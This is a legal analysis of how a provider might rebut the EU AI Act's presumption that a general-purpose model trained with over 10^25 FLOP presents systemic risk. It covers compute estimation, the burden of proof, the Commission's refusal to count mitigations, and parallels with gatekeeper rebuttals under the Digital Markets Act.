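# Rebutting the presumption of systemic risk for a general-purpose AI model under the EU AI Act

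## What the presumption is and what follows from it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Most of it covers AI systems, the finished products that people use, but one chapter covers the models inside them. Under that chapter, every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU has some duties, mainly to document the model. A company whose model presents "systemic risk" has many more duties.

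If training a general-purpose AI model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic additions and multiplications used to measure computing work), the EU AI Act presumes that the model is among the most capable in existence and treats it as a systemic risk. The provider may try to rebut that presumption. The provider is the company or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

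### From computation to systemic risk

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and fits into a variety of downstream systems. Large language models are the typical case, since the same model may draft contracts in one company's product and answer customers in another's. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, supplied a rule of thumb in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ("the Guidelines"). A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

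Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The standard is therefore relative to other models, and it shifts whenever someone releases a better one. The definition does not list dangerous skills or set a minimum score.

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach (how many people and businesses use it) or because the model harms, or can reasonably be expected to harm, public health, safety, fundamental rights, public security or society as a whole. It must also be capable of spreading at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*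 (2026) lists the Commission's examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities is classified as a model with systemic risk, and nobody has to show that the particular model endangers public health or poses any other specific danger. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. Article 51(2) adds the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, unless the provider shows otherwise. A regulator can therefore infer high-impact capabilities from the amount of computation, and systemic risk from those capabilities, without testing the model. Article 52(2) lets the provider contest this reasoning.

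### Why computation, and how good a proxy it is

Article 51(1) provides for classifying models by their capabilities, evaluated with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. But the Commission has to specify these in delegated acts (a form of secondary legislation), and it had not yet done so when it issued the Guidelines in July 2025. Classification therefore depended mainly on the compute figure.

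Training compute has practical advantages as a measure. Companies plan and allocate it in advance, so a provider knows roughly how much a model will use before training starts, whereas benchmarks can only be run once the model exists. Compute also combines model size and the quantity of training data in a single number that a provider can estimate fairly easily. The European Commission claims no more than this. In explaining its lower threshold of 10^23, it calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", a description that applies equally to the higher threshold.

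Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability, as two anonymous models in the annex to the Guidelines illustrate. One has 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The second model is less than a sixth of the size of the first and used about 1.7 times the compute, but it would be rash to infer that it is 1.7 times as capable, or even that it is the better model. Compute also doesn't measure the quality of the data or the skill of the engineers. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade publication Digital Magazin, argues that a very efficient architecture may reach more dangerous capabilities with less compute than an inefficient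 model just above the threshold.

So the proxy errs in both directions. It misses some dangerous models below the threshold, which the Commission can designate. Rebuttal matters only for the opposite error, when an unremarkable model is above the threshold and its provider has to deal with the presumption.

The presumption also has a weakness that grows with time, because the threshold is a fixed number while the most advanced models keep improving. Digital Magazin puts GPT-4-class models at a similar order of magnitude to the threshold, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023. A model that just exceeds 10^25 FLOP today is presumably some way behind the leaders, but the presumption still applies to it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act addresses this by requiring the Commission to adjust the threshold when technological developments make that necessary.

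The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, took up the problem in October 2025. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examine cumulative compute as a proxy for capabilities and compare two ways of estimating it, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters. They find that compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures and that the field needs standardised methods. The choice of method may determine whether a model near the threshold falls above or below it. They also ask how a regulator could check a declared figure or discover an undeclared training run, and discuss comparing results from different measurement methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. In their view, the time to notify the Commission is when a company commits its resources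 to pre-training, and providers need clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable certainty that a model will cross the threshold. They propose regular reviews of the threshold and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups, so that it keeps pace with the field.

It is uncertain how many models the presumption covers. When the Guidelines came out, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Fewer models exceed 10^25 FLOP, and outsiders can only estimate how many because developers of proprietary models generally do not publish exact figures. Open models are easier to assess. Digital Magazin reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly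 four times the 10^25 threshold.

### The estimate for an example model

Take a language model with 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. For large "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the annex to the Guidelines has a standard approximation, with P for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D = 6 \times (1.2 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

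The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. The forward pass, which makes a prediction, takes about two, and the backward pass, which calculates how to correct the parameters, takes about four. Unrounded, the example model's training compute is 1.08 × 10^25 operations, which is 8% over the threshold.

The provider may instead estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the chips actually reached. In one example, the European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for an Nvidia H100 chip, and 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, the example model needs about six million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 25 days. If the real utilisation was 40%, the same chip-hours would yield about 0.86 × 10^25 FLOP, which is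 below the threshold, so the estimate of utilisation can determine whether the presumption applies.

The Commission allows for some error in the estimate. A provider may use any method if it documents its assumptions and the estimate is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30%. For the example model, the true figure could therefore be anywhere between roughly 0.8 and 1.4 × 10^25. The margin does not raise the threshold, so a provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 has met it and must notify the Commission.

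The formula also covers only the main training run, but under Recital 111 of the Act, cumulative compute includes the compute used for activities and methods meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the Guidelines' general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. If the provider merges the weights of several models, or starts from the weights of an older one, the compute that went into those weights counts too.

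If a company generates training text with another model and does not make that text publicly accessible, it must count the computation used to generate all of it, including any text it discards, toward the threshold. For example, if a 120-billion-parameter model generates five trillion tokens and the company keeps only the best tenth, the computation for all five trillion still counts. At two operations per parameter per token, that is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to put a model at 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP over the threshold.

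Some compute stays out of the sum, at least for now, since the Commission notes that the list may change:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave), which only diagnose the model;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, where the only thing carried over is what the engineers learned;
- training the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one;
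- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training;
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

The exclusion for distillation is another reason a model's reported compute may not reflect its capability. A small model can gain a great deal of capability from a large parent model and still have a modest compute figure.

### What the provider stands to gain or lose

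A model remains subject to the Act after a successful rebuttal. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from the first two duties. They lose that exemption if the model presents systemic risk, so the classification subjects an otherwise exempt open-source developer to those two duties as well as the ones in Article 55.

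According to the European Commission, Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to bring out harmful behaviour. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level. It must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

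These obligations are ongoing. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and include everything the provider later does to the model, and risk assessment has to continue throughout. Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, or by other adequate means, but they can expect more questions if they don't follow the Code.

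Classifying a general-purpose model as having systemic risk adds to the duties its provider can breach, but does not change the sanctions. The Commission can fine the provider of any general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for providers with a turnover above 500 million euros, which includes the largest developers. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and order a recall from the market. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine.

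### Enforcement so far, and how far the Guidelines bind

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to accept or reject rebuttals since the same day. Its powers to investigate and fine took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission used its new powers within the month, though sources disagree about the day. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August 2026, while an article on the legal-news site Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is better supported. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of these models, and by 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had already spoken of the first use of the powers "this week", in Euractiv's *L'UE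 demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The later date, a Saturday, may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend, which is mentioned in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

One set of requests, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq. Providers of models with systemic risk have already received additional questions about Article 55, Mätzler reports.

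*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further detail on their recent safety incidents. It also covers an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, such as those about compute use.

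The compute threshold appears to be unchanged. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July and mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category. The provisions on general-purpose models continue as planned, including the systemic-risk obligations for the largest ones, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Neither the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated on 21 October 2026, nor the overview of changes in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) mentions a new compute figure. The Guidelines of July 2025 also seem to be current, although the Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw them.

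The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they set out the reading on which the Commission says it will base its enforcement, subject to a case-by-case assessment. A provider that thinks the Commission has misread the Act may be right, but its rebuttal goes to the Commission first, and it would then have to persuade the Court.

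## What the provider has to prove

Under Article 52(2), a provider whose model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", the model does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics", and that the Commission should therefore not classify it as a model with systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus left this wording in place, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a text consolidated to 27 July 2026. Nearly every phrase in the provision makes the provider's task harder, and the Commission and some legal scholars disagree about what "does not present systemic risks" means.

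### The wording of the exception

An argument is substantiated if evidence supports it. The Act does not specify how much evidence is sufficient. Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject the provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risk.

Those two tests differ, because a provider can document its benchmark results perfectly and still leave open whether the model is dangerous. Article 52(3) joins the tests with "and", so a provider could claim that the Commission has to reject its arguments only when they fail both. That claim seems weak, because under Article 52(2) the only purpose of the arguments is "to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, and good documentation alone doesn't do that.

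For disputes about capability, the European Commission's Guidelines add a requirement that the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This wording comes from EU digital markets law, and the word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52.

The meaning of "exceptionally" is less clear. The Commission explains that models above the threshold typically present systemic risks, but may not always do so. A provider should therefore explain what sets its model apart from the others above the threshold. But the threshold is fixed, and as more ordinary models cross it, it becomes normal for a model above it to lag behind the most advanced ones. If "exceptionally" meant "rarely", each model's chance of an exemption would shrink as more models came to deserve one, which can't be what the legislators wanted. The word makes more sense as their forecast of how often rebuttals would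 succeed. If the forecast turns out wrong, the Commission can raise the threshold under Article 51(3).

The words "due to its specific characteristics" refer to characteristics of the model. The Guidelines list information that bears on a model's capabilities, which gives a fair idea of what counts: architecture, number of parameters, amount of training data, how the provider curated that data, training techniques, types of input and output, expected use of tools, and context length (how much text the model can take in at once). A good security team or a careful incident plan is a characteristic of the company. Selling only to vetted customers is a decision about distribution, so it fits the phrase poorly. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, is a harder case because it changes the model's parameters, and nothing in the phrase rules it out.

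The provider then has to show that the model "does not present" systemic risks. Because "risks" is plural and has no qualifier such as "serious" or "unacceptable", the provider has to prove a negative about a whole category of risks with no clear boundary. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about general-purpose models and turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category.

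*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how the Code of Practice singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code also has a broader list that covers all the fields of harm in Article 3(65), including fundamental rights, and providers who sign must consider the whole list when they look for systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues object that the shorter list omits fundamental rights. A provider's rebuttal that covers only the four named risks may therefore be incomplete, since it could leave out harms such as large-scale discrimination.

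A systemic risk must meet all three conditions in Article 3(65), so the provider can rule out a risk by showing that it fails any one of them. The provider can use a different condition for each risk, but it still has to deal with every risk that the Commission could plausibly raise.

### The burden of proof

The European Commission's Guidelines place on the provider the "burden of adducing evidence" that the presumption should not apply. Lawyers often separate the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the decision-maker, and the Commission's phrase covers only the first. Article 52(3) in effect imposes both, because a provider that fails to demonstrate its case loses. The law firm Orrick also takes the burden of rebuttal to fall on the provider in *EU Commission* (2025), its comparison of the draft and final Guidelines.

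The recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, help to interpret its articles but create no rules of their own. According to *Recital 112*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy, the provider "should be able to demonstrate" that its model is an exception. The phrase implies that the provider bears a burden, but also that the procedure must make it possible for some providers to succeed.

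The same recital gives reasons for an early exchange. The AI Office learns which models are coming, and the provider can start talking to the AI Office before release. Early notice is especially important for models the provider plans to release as open source, because measures to comply with the Act may be harder to put in place after release.

Early notice makes the proof more difficult. A provider that expects to cross 10^25 FLOP may have to notify the Commission before training is complete and submit its arguments with the notification. It must then show what an unfinished model will be unable to do. Recital 111 of the Act acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after it reaches the market. Because the provider carries the burden of proof, that uncertainty counts against it.

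### Three ways out

A provider can argue that its model is not general-purpose (the generality argument), that it lacks high-impact capabilities (the capability argument), or that it has them but presents no systemic risk (the risk argument). The example model from the previous section, whose training compute is 8% over the threshold, can illustrate all three.

The Commission accepts in the Guidelines that a model which can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose, even if its compute is above the indicative threshold. This argument falls outside Article 52(2), which is for providers of general-purpose models. If it succeeds, it helps a provider more than a rebuttal would, because none of the duties for general-purpose models apply, including the basic ones in Article 53. The April 2025 draft of the Guidelines treated the argument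 as the rebuttal of a presumption of generality. Orrick points out that the final version no longer mentions presumptions here and treats compute and type of output as an "indicative criterion". If a provider relies on this argument without notifying the Commission, and the Commission disagrees, the provider has failed to notify a model above the threshold, and the Commission may designate the model and fine the provider.

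If the model is instead an ordinary chatbot, clearly behind the best ones, its provider can use the capability argument, which the Commission explains at greatest length. Systemic risks are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present them. The Commission wants evidence of what the model can do or is likely to do, including actual or forecast benchmark results. It will also look at how far the compute exceeds the threshold. An 8% excess should therefore count against the example model less than a 300% excess would, although the Commission does not specify how much weight the figure carries. It compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, not with a fixed level of ability.

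A provider whose model is as capable as the leading models would have to concede those capabilities and show that this particular model still does not endanger people on the scale that the Act covers.

Read literally, Article 52(2) provides only for the risk argument. The provider has to show that the model presents no systemic risks "although it meets that requirement". According to the paragraph's opening words, the requirement is the condition in Article 51(1)(a), that the model has high-impact capabilities. So the sentence seems to cover models that have these capabilities but present no systemic risks. A provider that denies the capabilities is arguing that its model doesn't meet the requirement.

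Recital 112 refers to requirements "that lead to the presumption", which supports a looser reading in which the requirement is simply the compute threshold. That reading also allows the capability argument. The Commission accepts both arguments in principle. It acknowledges in the Guidelines that even a model with high-impact capabilities may, in some cases, present no systemic risks. But it gives no example, and its only other comment on the risk argument rules out one ground for it.

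### Why the Commission does not count mitigations

In paragraph 40 of the Guidelines, the European Commission considers mitigations, whether existing or planned, "not suitable grounds" for excluding a model with high-impact capabilities from classification as a model with systemic risk. In the Commission's view, the model still poses systemic risks despite the mitigations, and the provider must continuously assess and mitigate those risks. The provider can, however, use the same mitigations to meet its duty to mitigate systemic risk under Article 55(1).

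Risk managers distinguish between inherent risk, which exists before any controls, and residual risk, which remains once the controls are working. The Commission does not use these terms in paragraph 40, but it in effect takes "present" in Article 52(2) to refer to inherent risk, while a provider that relies on safeguards takes it to refer to residual risk.

The best argument for the Commission is that it needs to keep supervising a model whose safeguards could later fail. Suppose the example model matches the leaders, but its provider has trained it to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and the refusals almost never fail in tests. If the Commission accepted this as a reason not to classify the model, the provider's duties under Article 55 would end when it learned of the decision. It would no longer have to track serious incidents, protect the model against theft, or attack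 its own model to find weaknesses. If someone published a way around the refusals three months later, the exemption would rest on a safeguard that no longer worked, and the provider would have had no duty under Article 55 to look for the problem.

The Guidelines contain a partial answer to this argument from supervision. If the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. Removing a safeguard, or learning that it has failed, would presumably be such a change, so the provider would not be wholly free of supervision. However, a provider can report only the changes it notices, and the slow spread of a technique for evading a filter is harder to notice than the filter's removal. Article 55 is the provision that requires providers to test for such evasion.

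A related argument is that Article 55 would be self-defeating if mitigations could cancel the classification. If a provider mitigated so well that its model no longer presented systemic risk, the model would lose its classification and the provider would no longer have a duty to mitigate. The provider could then drop the mitigations, and both the risk and the duty would return. Few legislators would intend that result, and the rule makes far more sense if the duty depends on the risk before mitigation.

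The Act's wording also gives the Commission some support. Under Article 51(1)(a), high-impact capabilities are enough for classification. According to Recital 111, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with high-impact capabilities should count as presenting systemic risks. Under Recital 97, the relevant obligations should always apply to these models because of their "potential significantly negative effects". A potential effect is most naturally read as one that might happen if the safeguards failed.

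Planned mitigations are also only promises, and nobody can test a filter that the provider has not built. Yet the Commission is willing to consider forecasts of capability, which nobody can fully check in advance either. It may treat the two differently because a provider can abandon a planned safeguard at any time but can't easily make a weak model strong without more training. The Commission does not give this explanation, but the two positions are hard to reconcile without it.

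### The case for a wider reading

The case against paragraph 40 starts from the wording of Article 52(2), which requires a provider to show that its model does not present systemic *risks*. If the legislators had wanted only arguments about capability, they could have asked the provider to show that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", a term they had already defined. They instead used "systemic risk", which has a longer definition that includes effects on the market and the ability to spread.

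Hacker and colleagues argue that, to be classified as posing systemic risk, a model must both have high-impact capabilities and exhibit systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. They concede that Article 51 appears at first glance to make high-impact capabilities sufficient, but they base their reading on the purpose and structure of the rules. If those capabilities were sufficient, they argue, any model among the most advanced would count as systemically risky even if it did not exhibit systemic risk, for example because it had "near-perfect guardrails".

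The Commission's reasoning leaves room for a provider to argue that its model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk. The Commission relies on the fact that systemic risks are specific to high-impact capabilities, which means that a model without those capabilities poses no systemic risk, but not that every model with them does. To reach that second conclusion, the Commission needs the classification rule in Article 51(1). Article 52(2) very much appears to let a provider challenge that rule's application to its own model.

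The recitals also support this side. Article 51(2) presumes that a model that meets the compute threshold has high-impact capabilities, whereas recitals 111 and 112 presume that it is a model *with systemic risk*. If the law presumes systemic risk, the provider should be able to rebut the presumption by disproving that risk. Recital 111 also allows thresholds and benchmarks to reflect how the provider will place the model on the market and how many users it may affect, so the legislators did not think distribution was irrelevant to risk.

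That last point is weaker than it looks, because the passage concerns the general thresholds and tools for assessing models and does not give each provider a right to have its own distribution plans considered. Under another part of the recital, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach. On that wording, a highly capable model stays in the category even if its reach is narrow.

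Paragraph 40 also leaves providers with little to support the risk argument. Most reasons why a very capable model might be harmless in practice are measures its provider has taken. If none of these count, it is hard to see which providers the legislators had in mind, and EU courts generally avoid readings that deprive a provision of practical effect. The Commission can answer that Article 52(2) still has plenty of effect through the capability argument, and that paragraph 40 excludes only one ground.

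Hacker and colleagues may well be right that systemic risk is a separate element which capability alone does not establish, and the Commission may also be right that the Act measures this risk before mitigation. The two views are compatible, and combining them probably fits the Act best. The word "risks" then has a meaning separate from capability, and a provider cannot escape Article 55's duty to mitigate systemic risk by complying with it. This reading would reject Hacker and colleagues' example of near-perfect guardrails but keep the rest of their account. However, the definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and a provider could reasonably argue that what is foreseeable depends on the safeguards in place, a question only the Court of Justice can settle.

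### What respondents wanted in the 2025 consultation

The Commission consulted on the Guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025. *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* invited responses from providers, companies that build on their models, civil society, academics, other experts and public authorities. The Commission's working document for respondents, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, covered how to rebut the presumption of generality but not arguments under Article 52(2) or whether mitigations count, so respondents had no draft of paragraph 40 to comment on. Orrick lists the process for contesting a classification among the parts that the Commission expanded in the final text.

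The software industry's trade association, BSA (2025), called the draft's compute thresholds arbitrary and asked for a qualitative test to decide which models are general-purpose, such as whether a model's core capabilities pose the significant risks that the Act covers. Applied to Article 52(2), this test would be close to the capability argument that the Commission already accepts, but it would focus more on dangerous abilities and less on general performance.

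The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and other financial firms, also doubted that compute is a reliable measure on its own. AFME's *Consultation Response* (2025) proposes looking at a model's architecture and range of tasks as well, and argues that regulated, well-defined uses such as credit assessment should not count as general-purpose because of compute alone. Under Annex XIII of the Act, the Commission weighs a list of criteria before it designates a model, and the *GPAI Consultation* from the research institute FIZ Karlsruhe asks for the same approach to generality.

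*Comments of ACT* (2025), from ACT | The App Association, a group of small software developers, came closest to addressing the dispute over risk, although most of it was about the draft Code of Practice. It asks regulators to consider how people use models as well as what the models can do, and to require demonstrable evidence that a model increases systemic risk beyond existing alternatives. Both ideas would help a provider making the risk argument. But the association also notes that systemic risks can arise from what a model *cannot* do, when people misunderstand its abilities. If the Commission adopted that view, a mediocre model with many users could pose systemic risk, and the capability argument would be much weaker.

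Three of these four responses come from bodies whose members would be subject to the duties or build on the models, and none comes from a civil-society group, so they do not represent the full range of opinion. They show that industry wanted a more discriminating criterion than a compute figure, but they are poor evidence of what anyone thought about mitigations.

### What is left of the risk argument

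Even with safeguards excluded, a provider could still argue that its model is weak in the areas that would make it dangerous. Suppose that the example model equals the leaders in translation, summarising and legal drafting, but is poor at programming and laboratory biology. The Act does not make clear whether a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the leaders in only some respects. If it must match them in all respects, the provider would be arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. If a few strengths are enough, the provider would be arguing that the model has such capabilities but does not pose systemic risk. Paragraph 40 does not rule out this second argument, because the model's weakness in biology is not a mitigation. The evidence would be much the same for both arguments, so a provider could sensibly make both. The risk of manipulation would be harder to dismiss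 for this model, since a model that writes very well may also be very persuasive.

A second possibility turns on the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings of the condition that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities:

- The *category* of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. This would exclude a great deal, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation.
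- The *level* of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones.
- The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too, such as producing text.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails. It fits the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and recital 110, which says that systemic risks increase with capabilities. On this reading, a risk that is roughly the same in older and newer models is not systemic, however high it is, which Hacker and colleagues regard as a defect in the law. A provider could rely on this reading by showing that its model gives an attacker no significant help beyond what less advanced models already give. It would have to compare the models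 directly on each serious risk, and a model that really is among the best will usually do better than its predecessors at something dangerous.

The provider might also contest the remaining conditions in Article 3(65), impact on the EU market and spread along the value chain. Low reach alone does not defeat the impact condition, because foreseeable harm to public safety or fundamental rights also satisfies it. It would be unwise to argue that such harm has no economic effect on the market. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge this narrow, economic reading of the condition but prefer a broader one, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the Union market. The provider has a better chance with the spread condition, since a risk that cannot spread to other companies' products is not systemic. But if only the provider's own choice of customers prevents that spread,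 the Commission may well treat the choice as another mitigation.

Paragraph 40 does not define mitigation, so a provider needs a way to tell a mitigation from a limit on the model's capabilities. A reasonable test is whether the danger would return if someone removed the measure. A filter on the model's answers is a mitigation under this test, because the underlying model is as capable as before. Leaving virology out of the training data might not be, because the model never learned the subject. The Commission lists data curation among the facts that bear on capability, which suggests that a provider should present such a choice as evidence of what the model cannot do rather than as a safeguard.

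## How a similar presumption has been rebutted in digital markets law

The word "manifestly" in the Commission's Guidelines comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 law on the largest online platforms. Like the AI Act, the DMA bases a presumption on numerical thresholds and lets companies contest it. The Commission has decided such challenges since 2023, and the EU courts have reviewed some of its decisions.

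### The gatekeeper presumption

Under the DMA, a gatekeeper is a company that runs a platform through which many businesses reach their customers. Gatekeepers have extra duties for each "core platform service" that the Commission lists in its decision, such as a search engine, browser or social network. As the General Court (2024), the EU's second-highest court, explains in its judgment on TikTok's owner ByteDance, a gatekeeper must meet three requirements. The DMA attaches a presumption to each:

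- **Significant impact on the EU market.** The company has an annual EU turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least 75 billion euros in the last one, and offers the service in at least three member states.
- **An important gateway between businesses and users.** The service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year.
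- **An entrenched and durable position.** The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

A company above the thresholds can contest the presumptions under Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act. This clause closely resembles the AI Act's rebuttal clause. Both require "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and let a company rebut the presumption only "exceptionally", but they differ in other ways.

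| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52(2) and (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The company meets the thresholds | The model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities |
| What the company must show | It does not meet the requirements for a gatekeeper | The model presents no systemic risks |
| Source of the exception | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's specific characteristics |
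| Weak arguments | The Commission may reject them if they do not manifestly call the presumptions into question | The Commission must reject them if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not demonstrated its case |
| Doubtful cases | The Commission may open a market investigation | No equivalent stage |

The DMA's reference to "circumstances" allows evidence about a service's context, such as its competitors and its users' habits, so an argument based on context has a stronger basis under the DMA than under the AI Act.

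The Guidelines also borrow the phrase "burden of adducing evidence" from recital 23 of the DMA. Under that recital, the Commission considers how far a service exceeds the user thresholds and how important it is among services of its kind. The Guidelines use similar factors, namely how far a model exceeds the compute threshold and how it compares with the most advanced models. The Commission will therefore probably apply the test similarly under both laws, although borrowing the DMA's wording in non-binding guidelines does not make DMA case law binding under the AI Act.

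### The services that escaped designation

*TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act* (Kroet, 2024) reports that the Commission designated 22 services run by six companies in September 2023. Seven other services met the thresholds but were not designated, three of them immediately and four after an investigation. These seven were about a quarter of the 29 services above the thresholds in the first round, so the word "exceptionally" has not made successful rebuttals very rare.

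Three rebuttals succeeded immediately, covering Google's Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's internet browser. According to the Commission's announcement, reproduced in VLAIO's *Digital Markets Act*, the companies had shown that these services did not qualify as gateways. The law firm Clifford Chance's *First gatekeepers designated under the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023) describes the arguments as "qualitative justifications", which suggests that contextual arguments can persuade the Commission when they bear on whether the service is a gateway.

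The Commission took longer over Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising. It thought that the companies' arguments "deserved an in-depth analysis", as quoted by Silicon Republic, and opened investigations of up to five months. On 12 February 2024 it decided not to designate any of the four, according to Pinsent Masons' *European Commission closes four Digital Markets Act investigations*. Under Article 3(5), arguments that manifestly call the presumption into question only allow the Commission to investigate, and these companies still had to wait for the outcome, although Wolters Kluwer's *A game of hide and seek* describes the presumption as already rebutted when the investigations began.

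According to Microsoft figures recorded in the ByteDance judgment, Bing accounted for 3.6% of search-engine activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, while Edge accounted for 5.8% of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome. ByteDance cited higher figures from the same Commission decision, including 10% of desktop searches for Bing and a 12% market share for Edge. The results therefore depended heavily on what was measured, even though use of these services is fairly easy to count.

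Microsoft could not argue that hardly anyone used Bing and Edge, because both had passed the threshold of 45 million users, but it could argue that they were far behind the leader. The rebuttal failed for TikTok, which had 125 million users, almost three times the threshold, and was about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram. These cases suggest that a tenfold gap can be enough to raise serious doubt and that a twofold gap probably isn't, but they don't show where the line between the two falls.

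For an AI provider, the nearest equivalent is the gap in capability between its model and the best ones. The same ratios can't be used, because a model with half the leader's benchmark score is not necessarily half as capable. But the example model exceeds the compute threshold by 8%, which is a better starting point for a rebuttal than TikTok's excess over the user threshold.

### What "manifestly" requires

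ByteDance notified the Commission and submitted its arguments on 3 July 2023. The Commission designated the company two months later without opening a market investigation. In court, ByteDance objected that the Commission had demanded "convincing" evidence, and argued that mere doubts or prima facie evidence (evidence that is enough at first sight) should have led to an investigation.

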